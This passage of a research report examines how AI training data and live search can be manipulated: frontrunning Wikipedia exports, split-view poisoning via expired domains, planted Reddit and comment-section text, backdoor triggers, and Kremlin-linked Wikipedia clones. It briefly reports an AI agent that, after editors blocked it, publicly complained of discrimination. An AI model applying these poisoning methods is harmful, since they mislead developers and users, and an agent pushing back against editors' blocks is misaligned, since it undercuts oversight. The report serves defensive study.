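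Software can catch an invented reference by testing whether the link or book number works, but it would miss a real reference that doesn't support the claim, as in the beetle example. To catch that, a volunteer has to read the cited work, which may be in French. Even if the work doesn't support the claim, the claim may still be true, which makes it awkward to delete. Developers commonly strip footnotes from Wikipedia's text before using it as training data, so the mismatch can't be detected there.

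### Automation in smaller editions

Machine-made articles are much older than chatbots. The first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results, and some editions have relied on such programs ever since. Reeves and Simperl (2025) report in *Machines in the Margins* that programs generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Most of this text was made by filling templates with database values, a method that produces repetitive articles but does not make up sources.

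*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) gives a very different impression of Vietnamese. It audited 889 articles on chosen concepts across many editions and flagged those that came from a bot or from Wikipedia's translation tool. It flagged 13% in Vietnamese and 44 of 106 articles (41.5%) in Swahili, against 7% or less in most European editions. The two findings on Vietnamese can both be right, because bots tend to write about the many villages and species, while the audit looked at ideas that people care to write about themselves. The audit also recognised bots only by their user names, so it will have missed some.

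Bad machine translation does more harm in these languages because Wikipedia can be much of the text a developer can find in them. Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025 to close the Greenlandic edition after its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, complained that people who did not speak Greenlandic were filling it with machine-translated nonsense. A translation program trained on those pages would learn the nonsense as Greenlandic, and its users could post more of it.

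### The bans and how editors enforce them

Volunteers on English Wikipedia founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023. In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, one founder, Ilyas Lebleu, says they began after noticing unnatural passages and managing to reproduce the style with ChatGPT. Wikipedia's formal rules were introduced later, in stages.

| Date | Edition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
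| August 2025 | English | Administrators may delete clearly machine-written, unreviewed articles without the usual discussion |
| 24 November 2025 | English | Editors should not generate new articles from scratch |
| 15 February 2026 | German | Vote closes on a ban covering articles and discussion pages |
| 20 March 2026 | English | Ban on generating or rewriting any article text |
| May 2026 | Ukrainian | Ban similar to the English one |

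The August rule, known as G15, is deliberately narrow. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists the signs administrators look for: phrases addressed to a chatbot's user (such as "I hope that helps!"), citations that make no sense, and references that don't exist. Going by Wiki Education's count of invented sources, checking for nonexistent references would catch only a small minority of machine-written articles. The November guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, didn't cover existing articles, so an editor could still have a chatbot rewrite one.

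The March ban closed that gap, but it has two exceptions. Editors may use a language model to copyedit their own writing, provided it adds no content, and to help translate articles from other editions if, as Quartz puts it, they know the source language well enough. A tiny share of Wikipedia's editors voted on the ban. Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, gives the vote as 40 to 2, and other reports give 44 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, says only that more than 40 editors took part, which fits either count.

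The German vote was larger and closer, at 208 to 108. The 65.8% in favour was three votes short of the two-thirds majority that several opponents thought such a sweeping change should need. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the policy also forbids citing outside texts that are recognisably machine-written, the same problem the French volunteers are now cleaning up. The policy still allows AI to be used for spelling corrections and for translations that are checked.

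No Wikipedia edition has a test that proves a machine wrote a text. 林 reports that a high detector score is not grounds for speedy deletion on the English edition. That edition's published list of telltale signs is advice, not policy, because people also write that way. Volunteers use the scores and the list to decide what to read closely, then check the sources and the author's other edits. They can take doubtful cases to a public noticeboard. The German policy tells administrators to block users only when the evidence is very clear. One German voter objected that "without detection methods and procedures, it's not enforceable".

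Editors don't always agree on deleting articles, even in bad cases. Before the English ban, Wiki Education's staff proposed deleting several articles because chatbots had made up their content, but other editors cancelled the proposals. Automated accounts are easier to act against. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that editors blocked it and that it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI. Lebleu worries about how much such agents can produce, since one "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

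Deletion logs are public, so anyone can count what administrators have removed under G15. A rising count could mean better enforcement or more machine text, and it would not include articles that nobody noticed. The supply of volunteers may be shrinking, because editors start out as readers, and people who get Wikipedia's text through a chatbot don't see the edit button. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that human traffic had fallen by 8% while AI companies' programs visited more. He called the drop significant but not catastrophic.

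### Copies with changes

Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy the encyclopedia and change the copy, so people who don't want to deal with Wikipedia's editors can make their own version. Ruwiki, an openly Russian encyclopedia, began this way in 2023. It describes the 2022 massacre at Bucha in Ukraine as a "provocation", and its editors removed passages about the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin recruiting prisoners.

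The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm sanctioned by the US, UK and EU for Kremlin-directed disinformation, planned copies that would hide their origin. Bloomberg obtained 73 of the firm's internal files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, and Baker and Bengani published an account of them in June 2026. Most of the files lack the SDA's logo, but European officials and researchers think they are genuine.

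| | What the files describe | What Bloomberg could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | A Wikipedia clone with invented crimes by a leading politician; 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia, suspended on 9 June 2026 |
| Germany | 200,000 pages already created; 100 articles edited a month; six AI platforms "trained" a month | Nothing, since the files do not name the sites |
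| Think tanks | Fake institutes that publish Kremlin-friendly analysis | One site, which rewrote a French institute's paper and added a conclusion the paper does not contain |
| Wider network | Screenshots showing 42 websites | All 42 existed, almost all at one Russian internet address |

The Armenian sites are the closest thing to a result, but their link to the SDA is circumstantial. They were registered in January, but the file proposing an Armenian clone is dated 14 April. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey, and the company that hosted one of the sites has a Turkish office. Websites run by a group that works with the SDA credited their pictures to that site, although the pictures were freely available elsewhere. The site's page on the Armenian diaspora matched the Russian-language Wikipedia's, except that it left out the references to the end of the Soviet Union. The hosting provider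 suspended all three sites two days after Armenia's election, which Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won decisively, and has not explained why.

The German figures deserve more suspicion because they come from an agency writing to the officials who pay it, which has reason to exaggerate its activity. An outsider also cannot "train" ChatGPT in the ordinary sense. The word might mean publishing pages for crawlers to collect, getting them into live search, or something that would have no effect. Second-hand accounts have already blurred the claim. Zaikova, summarising the story for the Ukrainian news site Babel, writes that the campaign planned to create 200,000 pages, but according to Bloomberg's document, they already existed. Baker and Bengani report no test of whether any chatbot repeated this material.

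Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that such copies can last, because without a large body of editors they go out of date. Outdated copies would probably attract few readers, but crawlers could still collect them for training data. Duplicate removal is probably a bigger obstacle to their inclusion, because a lightly altered article is a near-duplicate of Wikipedia's, though the altered version could be the one that is kept. Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department official, thinks developers may be able to protect English-language chatbots. She worries more about smaller languages, for which developers may employ too few people who can read the sources.

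In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a much larger imitation of Wikipedia, with roughly 800,000 machine-written articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. The Decoder calls it notably biased on sensitive political subjects. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a little over a dozen questions, including ones about the pay of an Iranian militia and about a British historian. The model did not cite it when the reporters asked about well-known falsehoods, such as those about the attack on the US Capitol, so this looks like another data void, where few other sources cover the topic.

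The citations are evidence only about live search, not about training. A memorisation test for training on Grokipedia would be unusually hard to interpret, because a model that completed a passage Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia could have learned it from either site. A tester would have to find passages that xAI's model wrote itself.

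## Timed edits and expired web addresses

Wikipedia's volunteers can undo a bad edit on the live site, but not in copies that people have already downloaded, and AI developers train on such copies. For image datasets, someone checks a picture when they add its web address to a list, but a developer who visits the address a year later may get a different picture. In both cases, the copy used in training can differ from the one somebody reviewed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an outsider could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, without poisoning any public dataset or editing Wikipedia.

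### Bad edits in Wikipedia's exports

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asks developers not to crawl the live site and offers them exports of the whole encyclopedia instead. In 2022 it made an export of the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. A program copied each article as it stood when the program reached it. If someone added a false sentence ten minutes before that moment and an editor removed it ten minutes after, readers could have seen the sentence for twenty minutes, but it would stay in that export permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for deliberately timing such an edit so that it is copied before an editor removes it.

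An edit made at a random time would probably be reverted before the export copied it, because about half of all reverts come within five minutes. But the export followed a public schedule and ran in much the same way each time, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would copy an article to within about 30 minutes. Wikimedia didn't publish the true copying times, so they estimated those too, with an average error of at most 27 minutes.

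The researchers also needed to know how long bad edits last, so they went through all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by the words editors use in their comments. About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

They then combined the two measurements to estimate how many articles in the export would contain a bad edit if someone made one well-timed edit to every article. An edit would fail if the program copied the article before the edit was made or after an editor had reverted it. Where the copying time was uncertain, they assumed whatever was worse for the attacker. On these assumptions, 6.5% of the articles would contain the bad edit. This is a share of articles, not tokens, so an article with one altered sentence counts as much as one that is entirely false.

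The 6.5% is a cautious estimate of how often the timing would work, but it greatly overstates how much of Wikipedia anyone could alter. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikimedia would slow down or block anyone who tried to edit millions of articles in a day. The figure is better read as the odds for a single article, about one in fifteen. Even a successful edit has no effect unless a developer uses that export. The Olmo team used a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, so an edit that was only in the April export would not have reached its model.

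Timing also matters only for edits that volunteers would soon notice. The Casio watch's wrong release year must have got into years of exports without anyone planning it. Frontrunning would be more useful for text that any editor would remove, such as an advertisement or a string of odd words. The odd words could trigger a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in a model's input.

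Smaller editions are often more exposed because they take less time to export, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Developers also often depend most on Wikipedia for the languages with smaller editions.

In English, Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen from over 75% of the words used to train BERT in 2018 to 1.5% of the Pile in 2020 and at most 0.04% for Olmo 3. The same bad edits would make up a much smaller share of training text today, though the number of planted documents may matter more than their share.

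### Pictures behind expired addresses

A collection of five billion images takes up hundreds of terabytes, and distributing copies may infringe copyright. Dataset publishers therefore usually release a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and developers download the images themselves. The best-known lists come from LAION, a non-profit research organisation.

These addresses depend on domain names, which owners must pay to renew. If an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the domain and decide what its old addresses return. A developer who uses the list would then download the new owner's picture with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They checked which domains had expired and how much they would cost to buy.

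| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an outsider could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

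At July 2023 prices, someone buying the cheapest expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but even a new list has some. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can only poison pictures that people download after the purchase. To measure how often people still download them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

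They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, namely domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that is fairly weak evidence because about 45% of its images had changed in some way, and they could examine only a few thousand of the four million domains involved.

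To test the effect, the researchers trained a model that matches pictures with captions on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model then gave the chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, an image filter built on the model wrongly flagged 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as sexual content. Both tests used image models, so they don't show how a language model would respond to planted text.

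Text is much less exposed to this attack because text datasets usually contain the text itself. If a news site's domain expires today, whoever buys it can't change the articles that Common Crawl archived in 2023, and every developer who downloads that release gets the same words. The new owner could still publish false articles for the next crawl to collect, and the domain would keep the old site's link score for as long as other sites kept linking to it. Criminals already buy expired domains for their leftover trust, but Carlini and colleagues didn't measure how much text could enter a crawl this way.

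### Checking that nothing has changed

A publisher can protect a list of addresses by adding a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The developer's software computes the code again after downloading and discards every picture whose code doesn't match.

Websites constantly change pictures for innocent reasons, such as making them smaller, and a changed picture no longer matches its original hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who kept only the matching images would lose two thirds of the dataset, nearly all of it for no security benefit. COYO-700M has a kind of hash that ignores small changes, but an attacker can design a different picture that still matches it.

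Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six of the datasets, four of them LAION's, now come with cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading them did not check the hashes. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the first version of the paper appeared.

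The committee that accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that those protections had been missing from every large dataset released in the previous decade. Both points seem accurate to me, but the second is why the work was useful, since hardly anyone had applied this old remedy.

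LAION's hashes also helped it remove links to images of child sexual abuse. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web addresses, included such links. LAION (2024) withdrew the list and compared its hashes, computed in March 2023 because of the poisoning study, with those that child protection organisations keep of known abuse images. It removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open a picture. The revised list still holds only an address and a hash for each picture, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. LAION recorded 4,269 downloads of one part of the revised list in a single month in mid-2026.

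A matching hash shows only that a picture hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. LAION built its list from web pages collected up to September 2022. Unless it computed the hashes from files saved earlier, any picture swapped before March 2023 would pass the check.

Hashes don't help against frontrunning either, because the bad edit is already in the export when Wikimedia computes the hash. They can reveal a damaged file, but only if the hashes are correct and somebody checks them. OloffTheMeta (2025), in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*, reported that a file of English Wikipedia's articles had grown to about 75 gigabytes. Its hash files were also wrong. Wikimedia's staff suspected that a program had crashed and restarted several times, adding the articles to the file again each time. A volunteer who shared copies of the exports guessed that 99% of users hadn't noticed.

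### Giving editors time to revert

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to Wikipedia's exports. One is to copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. An attacker would then have to keep the bad edit in place for much longer. English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so spreading the export over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. It also relies on an average, and vandalism can last longer on articles that hardly anyone watches.

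The other change is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any reverts made in the meantime before publishing. About 50% of reverts come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. A day's delay matters little to a model developer, since months usually pass before a new model is released. Deciding whose reverts to accept is harder, because an attacker could also use a revert to remove accurate text.

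Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but there is little sign that it has adopted either change. According to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, staff decided in January 2026 to publish a new kind of export and stop the mid-month ones. This gives attackers fewer exports to target, but the entry contains no plan for random order or a wait. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, the aim was to build the new exports from a stream of edits and publish them at most two days late. That delay would help only if the system used it to apply reverts. A regular check, also described on Phabricator, looks for missing or mismatched versions of articles, so it would not catch vandalism that the system had copied correctly.

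The 6.5% estimate describes the old export system and may not hold for the new one. The old system still exists, and staff said in early 2026 that they had no plan to stop using it for the file of current articles. By August, however, Wikimedia was directing users of its old text exports to the new ones. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also publishes a dataset that it calls "a photograph of Wikipedia as it stood at one point in time". The May 2026 version would include any vandalism on the site at that moment.

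Developers could solve much of this themselves. Wikimedia's full exports include past versions of each article, so a developer could choose the latest version that had stood for a week without a revert. The main difficulty is handling terabytes of old text. The method would also still keep any error that nobody had noticed.

### Official advice

The US National Security Agency endorsed most of these remedies in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which it wrote with two other US agencies and with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document advises publishers to attach hashes to their data and developers to discard data that doesn't match them. It advises Wikipedia and similar sites to randomise their exports or to freeze edits until someone has reviewed them, and it advises developers to use only exports that a trusted party has verified. The guidance does not bind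 LAION, Wikimedia or any AI company.

The guidance overstates the evidence when it says that industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues only calculated that figure, and they said that account blocks would probably prevent such an attack.

The agencies' advice on web crawls is harder to apply, because a crawl has no reviewed original to compare with and no editors who undo bad changes. They recommend relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That would stop someone who controls a few expired domains, but it would work badly against laundering, since paid press releases and the coati's invented nickname also appeared in several places at once. The agencies recommend that organisations that can't check the data properly avoid web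 crawls altogether until better safeguards exist, but few developers of large language models could do that.

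## Comment sections and forums

Someone can often get their text onto a well-linked website by leaving a comment, without having to buy the domain when it expires or fool the editors. The comment appears at the same web address as the article, so a crawler stores the two together, and most later steps treat them as one document.

A planted comment benefits from nearly everything that makes the page look trustworthy. Links to the article raise the link score of the whole domain. A blocklist either excludes the whole domain or leaves all of it in, including the comments. A quality classifier gives one score to all the text on a page, and a 40-word comment under an 800-word article can't change that score much. Removing duplicate documents doesn't catch a comment posted under a hundred articles, because each page is a different document, though some pipelines also delete repeated passages.

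On a forum, strangers write the whole page, and its reputation comes from the site and from other users' votes. AI companies pay for text from Reddit, a collection of topic forums called subreddits. Fast Company Middle East cites a Reuters report that Google pays $60 million a year, and an analyst's estimate that OpenAI's deal could add $40 million to $50 million. The payments cover the whole archive, and nobody has checked each post in it.

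Live search illustrates this borrowed standing. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Over 176 questions, pages that the public can edit or post on made up 17–23% of the addresses fetched by three open programs, and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. The researchers then altered some search results before the open programs received them, without changing the real pages. In one test they added a sentence about Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant near Austin, to the excerpt from a Reddit thread. The resulting report called it "highly recommended" and cited the thread. A reader could see from the citation that the claim came from Reddit, but not that it rested on a single sentence from a stranger.

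Across the topics tested, a single altered excerpt led the programs to name the planted product or place in 38–51% of the runs in which they received it. These figures don't measure any effect on training.

### Machine-written text on Reddit

Measurements of machine-written text on Reddit are mostly lower than those for the web as a whole, even though a language model can write a comment for almost nothing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of Common Crawl pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected domains and 27.5% on the least connected.

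In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector over nine million Reddit comments from 51 large subreddits, posted between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector was at least 99% sure, and they excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens. The monthly share of machine-written comments peaked at 8.5% in a subreddit for teenagers, 7.7% in one on men's fashion and 6.3% in one where people ask scientists questions. In the politics subreddit it never passed 1.3%. About 2% of active users posted all the machine-written comments.

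These are meant to be low estimates, and relaxing the threshold to 95% doubled them. The highest peak is also doubtful because the detector was already flagging comments in the teenagers' subreddit before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers read some of those comments, they found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. Teenagers may equally well have written some of it.

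In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested the same detector, Fast-DetectGPT, and found that it could not reliably separate machine-written comments from human ones. Their comments could be as short as 200 characters, which made the task much harder than it was for La Cava and colleagues. They added a second detector and compared 26 subreddits where people ask for practical advice with 90 about hobbies such as knitting, before ChatGPT and again in 2024–25. The share of machine-written posts rose two to three percentage points more in the advice subreddits, but there was no such difference for comments.

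The comparison is very useful because it cancels out any constant error in the detectors, but it also cancels out any increase in machine-written text that was equal in both groups. If bot posts had increased equally in the knitting and legal advice subreddits, Ibrahim and Zaki would not have detected the increase.

The newest figures come from Pangram, the company whose detector Wiki Education used on its students' work. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram classed 98% of Reddit replies as human-written between April and June 2026. Among standalone posts, it classed 3% of those with 50 to 250 words and 13% of longer ones as fully AI-generated. PPC Land reports that the sample consisted of posts seen by users of Pangram's browser extension who had agreed to share their data. People who install an AI detector may not read the same subreddits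 as everyone else, and the extension ignored anything under 50 words, which excludes many comments.

Machine-written comments were probably still a small minority on Reddit in mid-2026. The number of machine-written comments is only loosely related to the number of planted ones, because a person may use a chatbot to tidy up an honest answer, and a marketing agency can pay people to write planted comments by hand.

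Votes don't seem to filter out machine-written text, either. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine-written and human comments across 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The scores differed clearly in about a quarter of these, and the machine-written comments scored higher in all but one of those cases. A dataset builder who keeps only upvoted text would therefore keep much of the machine-written text.

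Ordinary training-data filters don't reliably remove machine-written comments. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, had 35 language models write comments for YouTube videos, bundled the comments into longer documents and ran them through a typical sequence of filters. When several models wrote about different aspects of a video, the filters kept about as much of their text as of the human comments. They kept comments from a single model less often, because those comments resembled one another.

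### Companies that plant forum posts

Marketers were planting Reddit posts to influence Google's search results before they did it to influence chatbots. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes ReplyGuy, a service that promoted its clients' products in replies from its own pool of accounts. Reddit has banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder displayed as examples.

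Since then, chatbots have also become a target. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products had been secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Moderators can see suspicious accounts and posting patterns, but not who pays for them.

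Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM helps brands get into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit has since removed some of those posts, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg story. Some of Ahmed's clients had set up their own subreddits, which made them the moderators. That is a serious weakness, because volunteer moderators carried out more than half of all removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025.

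Reddit says its automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, an increase it attributes to better detection. It denies that spam has grown much. Outsiders can't check this, because the count depends on both the amount of spam and how well Reddit detects it, and leaves out any spam that Reddit missed.

Paid posts are hard to identify from the outside, even on close inspection. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. For one brand, 5% of accounts had written 31% of the recommendations in threads where people asked what to buy, against about 8% expected by chance. But accounts that mentioned brands heavily were on average four and a half years old and active in 66 subreddits, like a comparison group. Unpaid enthusiasts can also recommend one knife repeatedly, and Vijeh concludes that the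 data shows the concentration but not who, if anyone, paid for it.

How much people gain by planting claims on Reddit is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis that ranks Reddit as the most cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI answers. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports another analysis, in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 1.8% in June 2025 to 1.2% that October. Axios calls this fall slight, but the share dropped by a third. The analyses may both be right, because chatbots cite so many sites that one with only 1% or 2% of citations can rank first.

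If ChatGPT cites a post within a day of its publication, it found the post through live search, not training. Such posts could still enter training data. If Reddit removes a post after a week, the post remains in any copy a developer made during that week, just as vandalism can remain in an old Wikipedia export.

### From comment box to dataset

Graf and colleagues have made the most careful estimate of how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the three probabilities introduced earlier: that someone can add text to a page, that the crawler and text extraction capture it, and that the filters keep the page.

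The researchers began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they posted nothing online. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with invented questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used to produce the Olmo 3 training data.

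| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and spam addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Together the three filters keep 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages that reach them. The whole formula is then

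P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, which doesn't follow from these numbers but is close enough to make no practical difference.

Most of the losses have little to do with the comment's content. Many pages would have failed without it because they are too repetitive or in another language. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the planted text may have lowered the pass rate slightly, though Graf and colleagues don't consider the effect significant. They also had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. One comment that passed, which claimed that "gravity does not exist in Australia", had a quality score almost 300 times the cut-off for its topic.

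Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 collection (0.067%). This comparison exaggerates the attack's scale. An attacker would have to comment successfully on every page in the crawl that has comments to reach 0.13%, and each comment would be a few dozen words, while a Wikipedia document is an entire article.

The 3.4% is probably too high as well, since it is based on treating every comment system as open to anyone. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. People can register to post on the others, but if those pages were closed entirely, the final probability would fall to about 0.03%. Many sites also hold comments for approval or run spam filters. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that such protections, which don't show up in an archived page, could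 make their estimate too high.

They also acknowledge that they tested only one set of filters. A lab that runs its own crawler and strips out comments during extraction, a defence they recommend, would have a probability near zero. A lab that keeps pages in every language would lose far fewer pages than Olmo's pipeline does.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Advertisers also put text on other people's pages, and they can reach thousands of sites without asking each owner. To test whether advertisements could carry text into training data, Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. They found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that are filled by a script Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

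A crawler that runs scripts does little better. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, three quarters of the ad slots held a frame from another domain, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. A further 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code, with nothing from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles, which site owners publish as ordinary text. Those presumably reach the archive as easily as the paid press releases DFRLab found there.

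Comments face another obstacle in some pipelines because developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed all the filters by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The effect depended greatly on what was planted.

| What the planted text contained | Share of pages where it survived |
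|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| A trigger phrase followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% (the phrase) |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A trigger phrase followed by random characters | 1.2% |

A paraphrase is supposed to change a text's wording but keep its meaning. A competent rewriter therefore keeps a claim about Boeing and Airbus but removes a trigger phrase, which is a meaningless string of letters. Harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, but without their trigger they no longer form a backdoor.

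Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against backdoors but poorly against belief manipulation. It may even help hide a claim's origin. Only about half of the surviving claims kept their question-and-answer form. The rest had become ordinary statements in encyclopedic English, which a later filter would be even less likely to flag as former comments.

### The effect on small models

To find out whether such comments change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, ranging from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first company, planted 40 in the training data and kept 20 for testing. They then checked how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the chosen company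 than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

The table below shows the results at the lowest poison rate, 0.001% of tokens. The planted-token column is calculated from the paper's figure of about 40 training tokens per parameter for each model.

| Model size (parameters) | Planted tokens | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after post-training (points) |
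|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

Planting one token in 100,000 moved the largest base model from 52.5% to 63.7%, a change of 11.2 points. Planting ten times as many moved it by 18.7 points, and a hundred times as many by 19.0, so the effect levels off.

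Post-training on example conversations removed most of the shift. In the largest model, 2.3 points remained at the lowest rate of planted text and 2.6 at the highest. Shifts this small are probably partly noise, because the test had only 60 questions and a hundred times more planted text should have made a bigger difference.

The wording of the planted text also mattered. The results above are for exchanges with labels marking a user and an assistant. These look like chatbot transcripts, and a filter could easily catch them. Graf and colleagues also tested exchanges without labels, which are closer to what people write under articles. At the highest rate, these shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the labelled ones. After post-training the shift was −0.3 points, so the unlabelled exchanges had no measurable effect on the largest assistant.

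### How many comments a large model would need

Graf and colleagues judge the attack practical based on a threshold of 250 poisoned documents, which they take from earlier work on backdoors. If each crawled page gives an attacker a 0.13% chance of getting a document into the dataset, reaching 250 takes attempts on about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have comments. Ordinary spammers could easily do that. But the researchers' own training runs were about belief manipulation, to which the threshold doesn't apply, and their rewriting test suggests that most triggers would not survive a pipeline that paraphrases pages.

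A separate estimate, made for this report and not taken from the paper, starts from the lowest rate in the training runs, 0.001%. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 150 million tokens, or 3 million surviving comments of 50 tokens each. A comment on a page that accepts it has a 0.719 × 0.055 chance of surviving, or about 4%, so the attacker would need to comment on roughly 76 million pages. Common Crawl's October 2026 release, at 2.16 billion pages, would contain about 73 million pages with comments. The attacker would have to post on practically all of them without a spam filter blocking any of the comments. Spread over a year, that is about 208,000 comments a day, or eight times the number of spam items Reddit's systems catch daily.

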